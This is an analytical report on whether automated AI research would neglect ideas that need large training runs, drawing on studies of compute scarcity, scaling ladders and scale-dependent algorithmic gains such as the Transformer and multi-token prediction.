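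According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, requires every change to pretraining to be tested on a ladder of models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before it can enter the final model, which uses 23 billion parameters at a time. The team first plots the error of its existing method against compute. If a changed model needs 100 units of compute to reach an error that the existing method would need 112 to reach, the change has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.12. Gains below 5% are too small to tell from noise. Models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal, so there is a limit to how small an informative test can be.

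The team also saves compute by occasionally training the next-largest model with many proposed changes at once, which can reveal changes that work alone but not together. A single large run can therefore check dozens of ideas, which weakens the contrast between a thousand small tests and one large one. But if each change must first do well on small models, these shared runs don't help ideas that fail at that scale.

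These ladders are less likely than successive halving to discard slow starters, because researchers can look at how an idea's gain changes with size instead of only its rank. But they use more compute. In the example, testing all 64 ideas at 1, 4 and 16 units and then the most promising one at full size would take 1,408 units, over five times as much as successive halving but only about a third of the compute needed to test every idea at full size.

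The Ling team studied more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that activating only a small part of the network for each token gave an advantage that grew with compute. That makes the design a scale-dependent improvement, a method whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. The team could see the trend in models far smaller than the trillion-parameter one it eventually built. However, a method that has no effect until models are larger than any in the tests would show no trend. Only retests of rejected ideas could show how common such methods are.

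Researchers with less compute have to stop testing at a much smaller scale. *ArchSpace* (2026), a framework for comparing model designs, tests each design at five compute budgets and then trains a billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that last run takes about 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth as many as the near-frontier experiment described earlier. An idea that needs more compute than this to show its value would look like a failure.

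Small tests can also take more compute than they appear to. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that very small models gave accurate trends only after about 256 trials of different settings at each size. If each of the 64 ideas needed that many trials, the first round would use 16,384 units, four times as much as testing every idea once at full size. The Ling and Beam teams avoid most of this work with formulas that predict good settings for each model size. But they fitted those formulas to their existing designs, so an unusual idea could fail its small tests just because the predicted settings do not suit it.

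## The case that human researchers already favour cheap tests

For most of AI's history, researchers have wanted more compute than they had, so a preference for small, quick experiments probably predates automation. One reply to the worry that AI agents will narrow research is that they would only inherit this preference from people. Their preference might even be weaker, because they have no careers to protect.

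On this view, the harm from automation depends on how much more agents would neglect than people already do. If a human laboratory leaves 30 of every 100 promising large experiments untried and an automated one leaves 32, automation has done little damage. But the same bias can do more harm when research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 good ideas that take little compute to test. If it tests 50 a year, it will have only the ideas it neglected left after 20 years, but if it tests 1,000 a year, it will reach that point after one.

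### How little compute most researchers have

Universities are a good place to study how researchers behave when compute is scarce. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traced the origins of 650 notable models. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the models in the top quarter for compute in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. The trend has continued. In 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of all notable models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

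Individual researchers often have only a few graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most of them use to train models. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. On four GPUs of the kind assumed in the earlier table, the larger trial would take 86 days and the near-frontier experiment almost 200 years.

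Researchers outside universities are short of compute too. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 15 had about 86% of the total. Most differences between academia and industry were not statistically significant. In the previous year, 57% of all respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, which suggests that they had chosen projects to fit the GPUs they had.

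### What they study instead

In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), two professors who study AI in video games, advise academics who can't match companies' resources. They point out that a university group that raises $50,000 for rented compute still can't afford one run like OpenAI's training of an agent to play Minecraft, which took nine days on 720 GPUs. The group would also have to pay for the failed attempts before it. Their suggestions include working on toy problems, using small models, analysing models that someone else has trained, and choosing specialised fields that companies ignore. Most of these replace a large experiment with a smaller one.

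Many academics seem to have done something similar, judging by publication records. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. When terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a branch's abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76%.

But the academic share can fall without any academic changing topic. If a branch has 80 academic papers and 20 others, and companies then add 60 more, the academic share drops from 80% to 50%. The share also falls when academics start writing papers with companies, because those papers don't count as academic-only. Academics were falling behind in compute-intensive work but had not abandoned it, since compute terms became more common in their abstracts too, by 17.8% on average, compared with 33.0% in industry's.

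Researchers with little compute also used large experiments that others had paid for. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Because Google had already trained and published the model, a university could study it with a few chips. What companies release therefore partly determines which ideas are cheap to test.

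Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to isolate the effect of the growing need for compute on who publishes. After a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, AI research soon needed far more compute, while other computer science changed much less. Using 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, they combined trends from outside AI to estimate what each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without this change. Technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 published 44 more papers a year per conference than estimated, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer.

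This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple trend, but compute may not be the only cause. Scarce expertise and large datasets also became more valuable after 2012. The top universities gained almost as much as the firms, even though Ahmed and Wahed say these universities also lacked compute. They did have trained scientists, and the firms collaborated mainly with these universities.

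More recent data suggest that the divide is sharpest in pretraining. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Studies of pretraining used significantly more than others, but only about 13% of the papers were about pretraining. GPU use did not differ significantly between academia and industry, or across fields or methods. However, the sample includes only accepted papers, so it misses experiments that nobody could afford to run.

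Academics also have good reason to choose work that needs little compute. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 and recorded the hardware they reported. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Per unit of hardware, the other papers received more than ten times as many citations. Papers with ten times the hardware ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher by citations. Fewer than 40% of the papers gave enough detail for a full calculation, and citations measure attention rather than progress in AI. But these figures still give a researcher who needs citations and has few chips a reason to stay with small experiments.

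### Would more compute change their choices?

Many researchers do not see compute as their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of US AI researchers with 410 complete and 123 partial responses. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

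CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran the survey and concludes that providing compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI research. That seems right for the field as it was in 2022. But 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and those who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough. The survey also came before ChatGPT, which drew much of the field toward large language models.

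Asking researchers what holds them back can miss the influence of compute, because those who have settled in a field that needs few chips will rarely have to reject a project for lack of them. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such areas held several lifetimes of work. Compute had clearly influenced this person's choice of topic, but someone like this could truthfully report never having rejected a project because of it.

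The finding about talent also makes human behaviour a poor guide to how an automated laboratory would behave. If skilled people are the scarcest input today, automation eases that shortage, and compute or data becomes the next constraint. A laboratory with cheap agents would probably not spend half of an enlarged budget on hiring.

None of this shows streetlight bias, though Khandelwal and colleagues come closest. They argue that academic groups often avoid experiments that involve pretraining because they assume they lack the resources. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Four GPUs needed 41 days to do the same training with ordinary settings, and 18 days with the best combination of known efficiency methods. The better-equipped academics in the survey had enough hardware for the 18-day version, yet only 17%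 of all respondents reported pretraining even models smaller than this.

Avoiding such runs might still be sensible, since the same four chips could complete several hundred small trials in 18 days. But Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field can miss. When OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP did very well in 2021, researchers gave much of the credit to its contrastive loss, the rule by which it learned to match pictures with captions. Controlled experiments showed around three years later that the loss deserved less credit, and by then the field may have settled on one approach too early.

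### Differences that compute does not explain

Even if chips were free, universities and companies would probably study different things. A doctoral student has a few years to write several first-author papers. A large project may occupy a whole team for years and produce a first-author paper for only one of them, so Togelius and Yannakakis consider it a poor fit for academic careers. Large training runs also need specialist engineers, whom few universities employ. Companies have hired away many of the academics who could lead such work. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

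Researchers also choose where to work by taste. Someone who enjoys mathematical theory may choose a university, and someone who wants to build products may choose a company. Their topics and compute budgets would then both differ, without either difference causing the other. A better test would compare similar researchers, only some of whom were given extra compute. The National AI Research Resource Pilot, a US programme that offers researchers computing power and other resources, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If it had to turn away good applicants, comparing the topics they later studied with those of successful applicants would reveal more than another survey.

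Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort papers from a large online archive by topic. They found that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and leaned toward deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. Companies have the most compute, so if scarce compute were the main cause of narrow research, academic research should have been the less diverse of the two.

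This finding is evidence against the claim that automated laboratories would just continue an old human habit. Researchers with few chips do seem to move toward small experiments, but leading companies, where most automated AI research is likely to happen, have tended to favour large ones. A shift away from large experiments would therefore be a change for these companies. It might happen if the number of agents grew so fast that each had as few chips as a university researcher has now.

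Both groups tend to work on whatever has a standard test, a habit that has little to do with the price of chips. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that research concentrates on a few benchmark datasets, and a dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an argument by Koch and Peterson that when prestige depends on beating the best score, improving a proven method is the safest choice. Benchmarks give quick, numerical answers, which can steer people toward easily scored questions. But deep learning models often score better simply by being larger, so benchmarks can also steer people toward large models.

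### Ideas that did not suit the machines

An idea may need a lot of compute only because nobody has built the right chip for it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had invented most of the methods they needed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a network. But general-purpose processors handled the arithmetic badly, and the field took about three decades to accept these networks as promising.

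The change came from GPUs, chips that engineers had designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Researchers could now test the same idea on a single machine instead of in a small data centre.

Hooker sees the same danger in today's specialised chips. Capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that are already popular. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Concentrating on methods that suit the hardware can also help. *Beyond Moore's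 Law* (2025) notes that once GPUs had made deep learning practical, the rush toward it brought rapid progress.

Compute shortages can also be temporary. In 2005, Google showed that training on far more text than universities could handle greatly improved machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how this dismayed academics, and how an academic group with modest hardware clearly won a competition for translation into English eight years later. Better hardware and KenLM, a program that made it much easier to train large language models of the older, word-counting kind, both helped.

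Engineers may be more eager to look for cheaper ways to train models when chips are scarce. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* makes this argument about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose engineers had far less compute than their American counterparts and found ways to train models at lower cost. Scarcity limited their choices, but it also led them to methods that make later experiments less expensive.

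### Where an automated laboratory would differ

AI agents don't need first authorship or have to graduate, which matters most for slow experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that two desktop GPUs, in a machine costing about $4,000, could train Pythia-1B in 108 days, while four top-end chips costing $130,000 could do it in eight. A student with a deadline may be unable to wait 108 days for one result, but an agent can start the run and work on something else. Economists have studied how strongly patience encourages bolder research, though more closely in biomedicine than in AI. Agents could also lose this patience if a laboratory rewards them for frequent results.

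A laboratory can also pool its chips, which separate university groups cannot. Suppose a hundred university groups have four chips each, and that chips lose no speed when pooled. Working separately, each group finishes one of the larger trials in 86 days. If all 400 chips ran the trials one at a time, the hundred trials would still take 86 days, but one would finish every 21 hours, so each result could guide the next test. The pool could instead run a single experiment a hundred times as large, which no group could attempt alone. A laboratory that pools its chips should therefore have a weaker bias than universities do. Pooling makes less difference compared with today's leading companies, which already pool their chips for large runs.

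Cheap labour makes some neglected questions worth studying. In the earlier cost example, agents cut the cost of testing the cheap idea from $11,000 to about $1,270, so a laboratory could now profit from an answer worth only $3,000. Candidates include repeating old results and checking which part of a successful model explains its performance, as researchers eventually did for CLIP. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) also expect AI assistance to let researchers explore more widely. However, most of the new questions would still be answerable with small experiments, so research could become more varied while large experiments remained neglected.

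Some of that labour could go into making unusual or larger experiments practical. Khandelwal and colleagues benchmarked nearly 3,000 configurations to speed up training by an average of 4.3 times. Agents could do this kind of repetitive search for every promising model. They could also write fast, specialised code for designs like capsule networks, which would reduce the software part of the hardware lottery, though they couldn't do much about the part that depends on chip design.

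Agents would lack independence from one another. Suppose an unfashionable idea needs a large experiment, and each of 100 human groups has a 2% chance of backing it. If the groups decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of one model all make the same decision, the chance is still 2%. Real people influence each other and real agents vary somewhat, so the true gap is smaller. But Feng and Liu also list convergent thinking among the risks of AI-assisted research, and Tang and Yang's agents produced ideas that clustered more tightly than human papers. A shared preference for small tests would be especially hard to correct, because no dissenting group would run the large experiment needed to show that it was mistaken.

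Agents' training data may also cover small experiments better than large ones. In Owen's interviews, researchers noted that the data lacks many details of organising training across large clusters, though it was unclear how serious an obstacle this would be. If it is serious, agents will do better work on small experiments, and a laboratory that gives them the work they do best will run more small experiments, whatever chips cost. Giving agents records of the laboratory's own large runs would help.

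Competition between laboratories could strengthen the bias whether people or agents do the research. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Bryan and Lemus in which firms race to make discoveries that build on one another. The firms choose lines of research that pay off soon and neglect others with larger long-term benefits. Suppose a slow project takes a year and is worth $60 million, while a quick one takes three months and is worth $10 million. A laboratory without rivals would choose the slow project, since four quick ones bring in only $40 million. But suppose that in each month of a project, a rival has a 10% chance of finishing the same work first and making it worthless. The slow project's expected value drops to about $17 million, while four quick ones are still worth about $29 million.

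Automation could make this worse by helping rivals move faster, while doing little to shorten a project that is mostly one long training run.

Human science has a partial remedy because some researchers work outside the competition. Togelius and Yannakakis urge academics to try things that shouldn't work, because a failed project costs a company money, but a university may still learn from it. They credit deep learning to researchers who kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect failure. An automated laboratory would have to create such outsiders deliberately, for example by giving agents built on a different model their own pool of chips and not judging them by this quarter's results.

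## Whether large gains show up in small experiments

A preference for small experiments does little harm if the ideas that do best in them also do best in large ones. People who worry that this preference narrows research doubt that this is so, while people who favour starting with ideas that take little compute to test mostly assume it. Researchers can check this for past improvements by training an old method and its replacement at several sizes and seeing whether the gap between them changes.

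### When two curves cross

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts better software as a leftward shift in the curve of performance against training compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. If the shift is the same size along the whole curve, one small trial is enough to measure it. If the new curve is also steeper, the gain depends on the size of the run.

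Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). If f(C) is below 1, the new method needs more compute than the old one.

Take an invented method with f(C) = (C/10¹⁸)^0.2. Its gain rises by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

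| Compute used by the old method | f(C) | The new method looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 0.40 | 2.5 times worse |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.63 | 1.6 times worse |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.0 | the same |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 2.5 times better |
| 10²² | 6.3 | 6.3 times better |

On the chip assumed earlier, the old method's run takes 25 seconds in the first row and almost 7,000 hours in the last. A laboratory that drops any new method that does worse than the old one at 10¹⁶ operations would miss one that saves 84% of the compute at 10²².

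Testing at both 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ would help, because the laboratory could see the deficit shrinking and calculate that the new method should match the old one at 10¹⁸. But small errors grow over a long extrapolation. If noise made the exponent look like 0.1 instead of 0.2, the laboratory would forecast only a twofold gain at 10²², whereas an apparent exponent of 0.3 would lead it to forecast a twentyfold gain.

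### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate that the training of language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The eight-month doubling time that Forethought uses comes from the same estimate. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and varied one component at a time, such as the rule for updating weights or the way the model encodes the position of each word. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed error.

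Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2. Together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which activate only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times too small.

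The missing gain might appear only in larger runs, so the team next trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token after another, whereas a Transformer processes all the tokens at once during training. The team measured error above an estimated floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, suggests the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

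A Transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same slope as a modern one, so the later refinements seem to help about equally at every size. The team found one other change whose gain depends on scale, which is how compute is divided between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. A laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

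Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. The 22,000-fold gain the team wanted to explain is still 6.5 times the total. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

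Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to compare growing compute with fixed compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. This suggests that large runs made good ideas much more valuable, but a small trial may still have been enough to find them.

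### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters. By the six-operations rule, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures are for about 65,000 times as much compute. Raising or lowering the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

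The comparison also uses only one LSTM baseline, which has a single layer. A two-layer version did worse, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD, an older rule for updating weights, much worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers, but with the right settings the difference turned out to be very small.

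The tests cover a short list of mostly older components. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists many methods in recent Chinese models that the team did not test, including training the model to predict several tokens at once. Some of those methods may help at every size. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant gain of 2, while Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree widely, but if either is right, 88% is probably too low.

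### The Transformer looked good from the start

Small tests would still have identified the Transformer as an improvement. At the smallest scale in the comparison, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer already helped more than any of the other changes. The fitted curves for the two architectures, if extended to lower compute, would cross at around 10¹³ operations, a thousandth of the compute at which the fit begins. A laboratory that ranked ideas by small trials would have underestimated the Transformer's eventual gain about 45-fold but still ranked it first, and successive halving depends only on the ranking.

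The point where the curves cross may depend on the task, though. Sanderson and colleagues cite speech research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes.

The steeper slope also took little compute to measure. The team's final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, an old model of chip. But the team knew in advance which two designs to compare. A full set of runs took about 12 hours, so repeating it for each of a thousand untested ideas would take about 500 days on the same eight chips.

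Chinchilla's correction is a better example of a gain that is hard to see in small trials. Assuming the Chinchilla results are correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a saving of about 7% at 10¹⁸ operations and 1% at 10¹⁹, but a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. A laboratory that compared the old and corrected recipes at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ would have seen a tiny advantage that shrank with scale, so both its size and its trend would have been misleading.

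Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his team's models. They also blamed a fixed warm-up period at the start of training and a parameter count that left some out. More careful analysis might have fixed the last two problems without a large run.

All these examples are methods that the field eventually adopted. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A history of successes doesn't show how many such algorithms laboratories have discarded.

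### Improvements that work at any size

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an improvement compute-dependent if its main benefits come at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples are rotary embeddings (which encode word positions) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range).

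For the Transformer, they compared published training runs on translation. In one comparison, the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about a 23-fold gain. A second comparison gave about 52-fold. Their final estimate was 20 to 50-fold, fairly close to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reached by extrapolation, though the tasks differ.

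They also trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse but roughly matched the baseline at the larger size. The trend was therefore visible in a small experiment, as it would be for the invented method above. But the runs stopped before any compute-dependent method beat the baseline, so a laboratory without hindsight would have had to decide whether to keep funding methods that had only roughly matched it.

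Sanderson and colleagues stress that researchers often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments and learn their full value later. A researcher may also have a theoretical reason to expect a method to do better at scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and so barely helped the small models researchers first tried it on.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Developers could still have produced half of them under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or with only eight H100 GPUs.

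That is good evidence that researchers can find useful things with small experiments, but half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Suppose the 18 innovations that took less compute to discover each gave a 1.1-fold gain, and the 18 that took more each gave a 1.3-fold gain. Multiplied together, the gains would be 5.6-fold for the first group and 112-fold for the second. The larger gains could just as well be in the first group. Developers with thousands of chips may also have run larger tests than they needed, in which case some innovations in the second group could have been discovered with less compute.

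Barnett also finds that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If both trends held for three years, development compute would grow eightfold and the compute for a full training run about 69-fold. The share of a full run's compute needed to test a demanding idea would then fall to about a ninth of its earlier level. This supports the view that laboratories can keep finding good methods with experiments well below full size, though such experiments can still require thousands of chips.

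### How far below full size a test can go

The risk of missing a good idea depends on how much smaller the test is than the final run. If a method's gain grows as C^k, its gain in a trial at one hundredth of full size is the full-size gain divided by 100^k, so it loses the trial if its full-size gain is less than 100^k. The table gives this threshold for the invented method's exponent, 0.2, and for 0.28, roughly the exponent implied by the LSTM and Transformer curves.

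| Size of the trial compared with the full run | Gains it would miss, k = 0.2 | Gains it would miss, k = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | below 1.6 | below 1.9 |
| One hundredth | below 2.5 | below 3.6 |
| One ten-thousandth | below 6.3 | below 13 |
| One millionth | below 16 | below 48 |

Most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested have a k close to zero, so a tiny trial would be enough to test them. For steeper methods, a laboratory that tests at a hundredth of full size would miss some moderate gains, and one that tests at a millionth could miss a breakthrough. Some people in online discussions guess that leading companies confirm new methods within a factor of 100 of the final run. The Ling team's wind tunnel, which extrapolates about a hundredfold, fits that guess. The team also looks at trends, so it should miss less than the table suggests. But an idea reaches that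 stage only if it survives its first small trial.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence matters less than it seems. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ with last year's methods, a 3.3-fold gain. At last year's training size of 10²⁵, the new methods would still give a 2.5-fold gain. The growth in compute inflates the measured gain only slightly because the company is comparing runs just a year apart.

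That seems right for measuring yearly progress, but the comparison covers only a threefold difference in size. If the gain kept shrinking at the same rate down to 10²¹ operations, it would fall to about 0.2, and the new methods would look almost five times worse than the old. Davidson could be right about the pace of progress even if small trials were unreliable for choosing which ideas to pursue.

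Small trials can also make an idea look better than it is at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training, helps when compute is low but does harm when compute is high enough.

A good idea that loses its first trial may succeed in a later, larger one. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as compute grows, since even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. Suppose a laboratory's small trials start at 10¹⁶ operations and grow 2.5 times a year, in line with recent growth in AI chip sales. After five years they would reach 10¹⁸, where the invented method catches up, so narrowing would only delay the discovery. But if the laboratory used its new chips to run more trials of the same size, as it might if agents multiplied faster than chips, the method would keep losing.

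### What Anthropic's smaller training runs reveal

Jared Kaplan, whose recipe the Chinchilla study corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in AI capability. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

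This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to test ideas near full size. If a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, a test at 1% of its size also takes a tenth as many operations.

But the figure covers training the models, not finding the methods that made the training efficient. If a laboratory tried 400 ideas, each at 1% of the size of a 5 × 10²⁵-operation run, the trials would use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, four times as many as the run itself. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said compute remains an important foundation for research and development.

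Anthropic's compute budget is large enough for expensive research. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. But much of the money goes to serving customers, so we can't tell from the total how much Anthropic spends on experiments.

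METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to estimate how much came from research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to productivity, AI's share falls below half. Tadepalli infers this increase from incentives, and the estimate concerns total research compute, not the size of experiments.

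Some recent progress also came from outside pretraining, the stage that Gundlach and colleagues and Barnett studied. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains. Forethought suspects that it works better at larger scales, but knows of no study that has measured f(C) for it.

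## Advances that needed a large run to prove themselves, and advances that did not

Researchers need results from larger runs to draw a scaling curve, so somebody has to pay for those runs before anyone knows whether a new idea will scale well.

A laboratory that sees a 5% gain from a method on a small model will probably keep it, even if it doesn't foresee a 50% gain on a large one. It is more likely to discard a method that performs badly on small models, so it matters how many famous advances performed badly at that scale.

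### Ideas that lost their small tests

For years the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of these assumptions. It cut each image into square patches and fed them to a Transformer as if they were words. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, this Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks.

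The team then trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 303 million images. The largest Vision Transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same collection. Training the Transformer took about 30,000 chip-hours on Google's TPUv3 chips, a quarter of what the ResNet took.

The small test had lacked data more than compute. On 9 million images from JFT-300M, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed, but on 90 million it did better. With the full collection, Vision Transformers matched the performance of ResNets using two to four times less compute. A laboratory could therefore have seen the idea's value with a small model, provided it had a huge labelled dataset. Reflection guards against this kind of mistake by requiring the small runs in its ladder of models to reflect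 the data constraints of the final run, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Multi-token prediction is a clearer example of an idea that needs a larger model. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several future tokens at once, at six sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. On programming problems, the small models did worse than next-token models of the same size, while the large ones did better. The largest solved 12% more problems than its next-token equivalent on one benchmark and 17% more on another. Gloeckle and colleagues think this is likely one reason other researchers had overlooked the method.

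Meta's experiments for the paper took about 500,000 GPU-hours, or 14 years on four GPUs, but the comparison that showed the method was worth keeping needed far less compute. The models trained on at least 91 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule and the prices assumed earlier, the smallest would cost about $230 to train and the largest about $10,000. A laboratory would have rejected the method after testing it on the smallest model but kept it after testing it on the largest.

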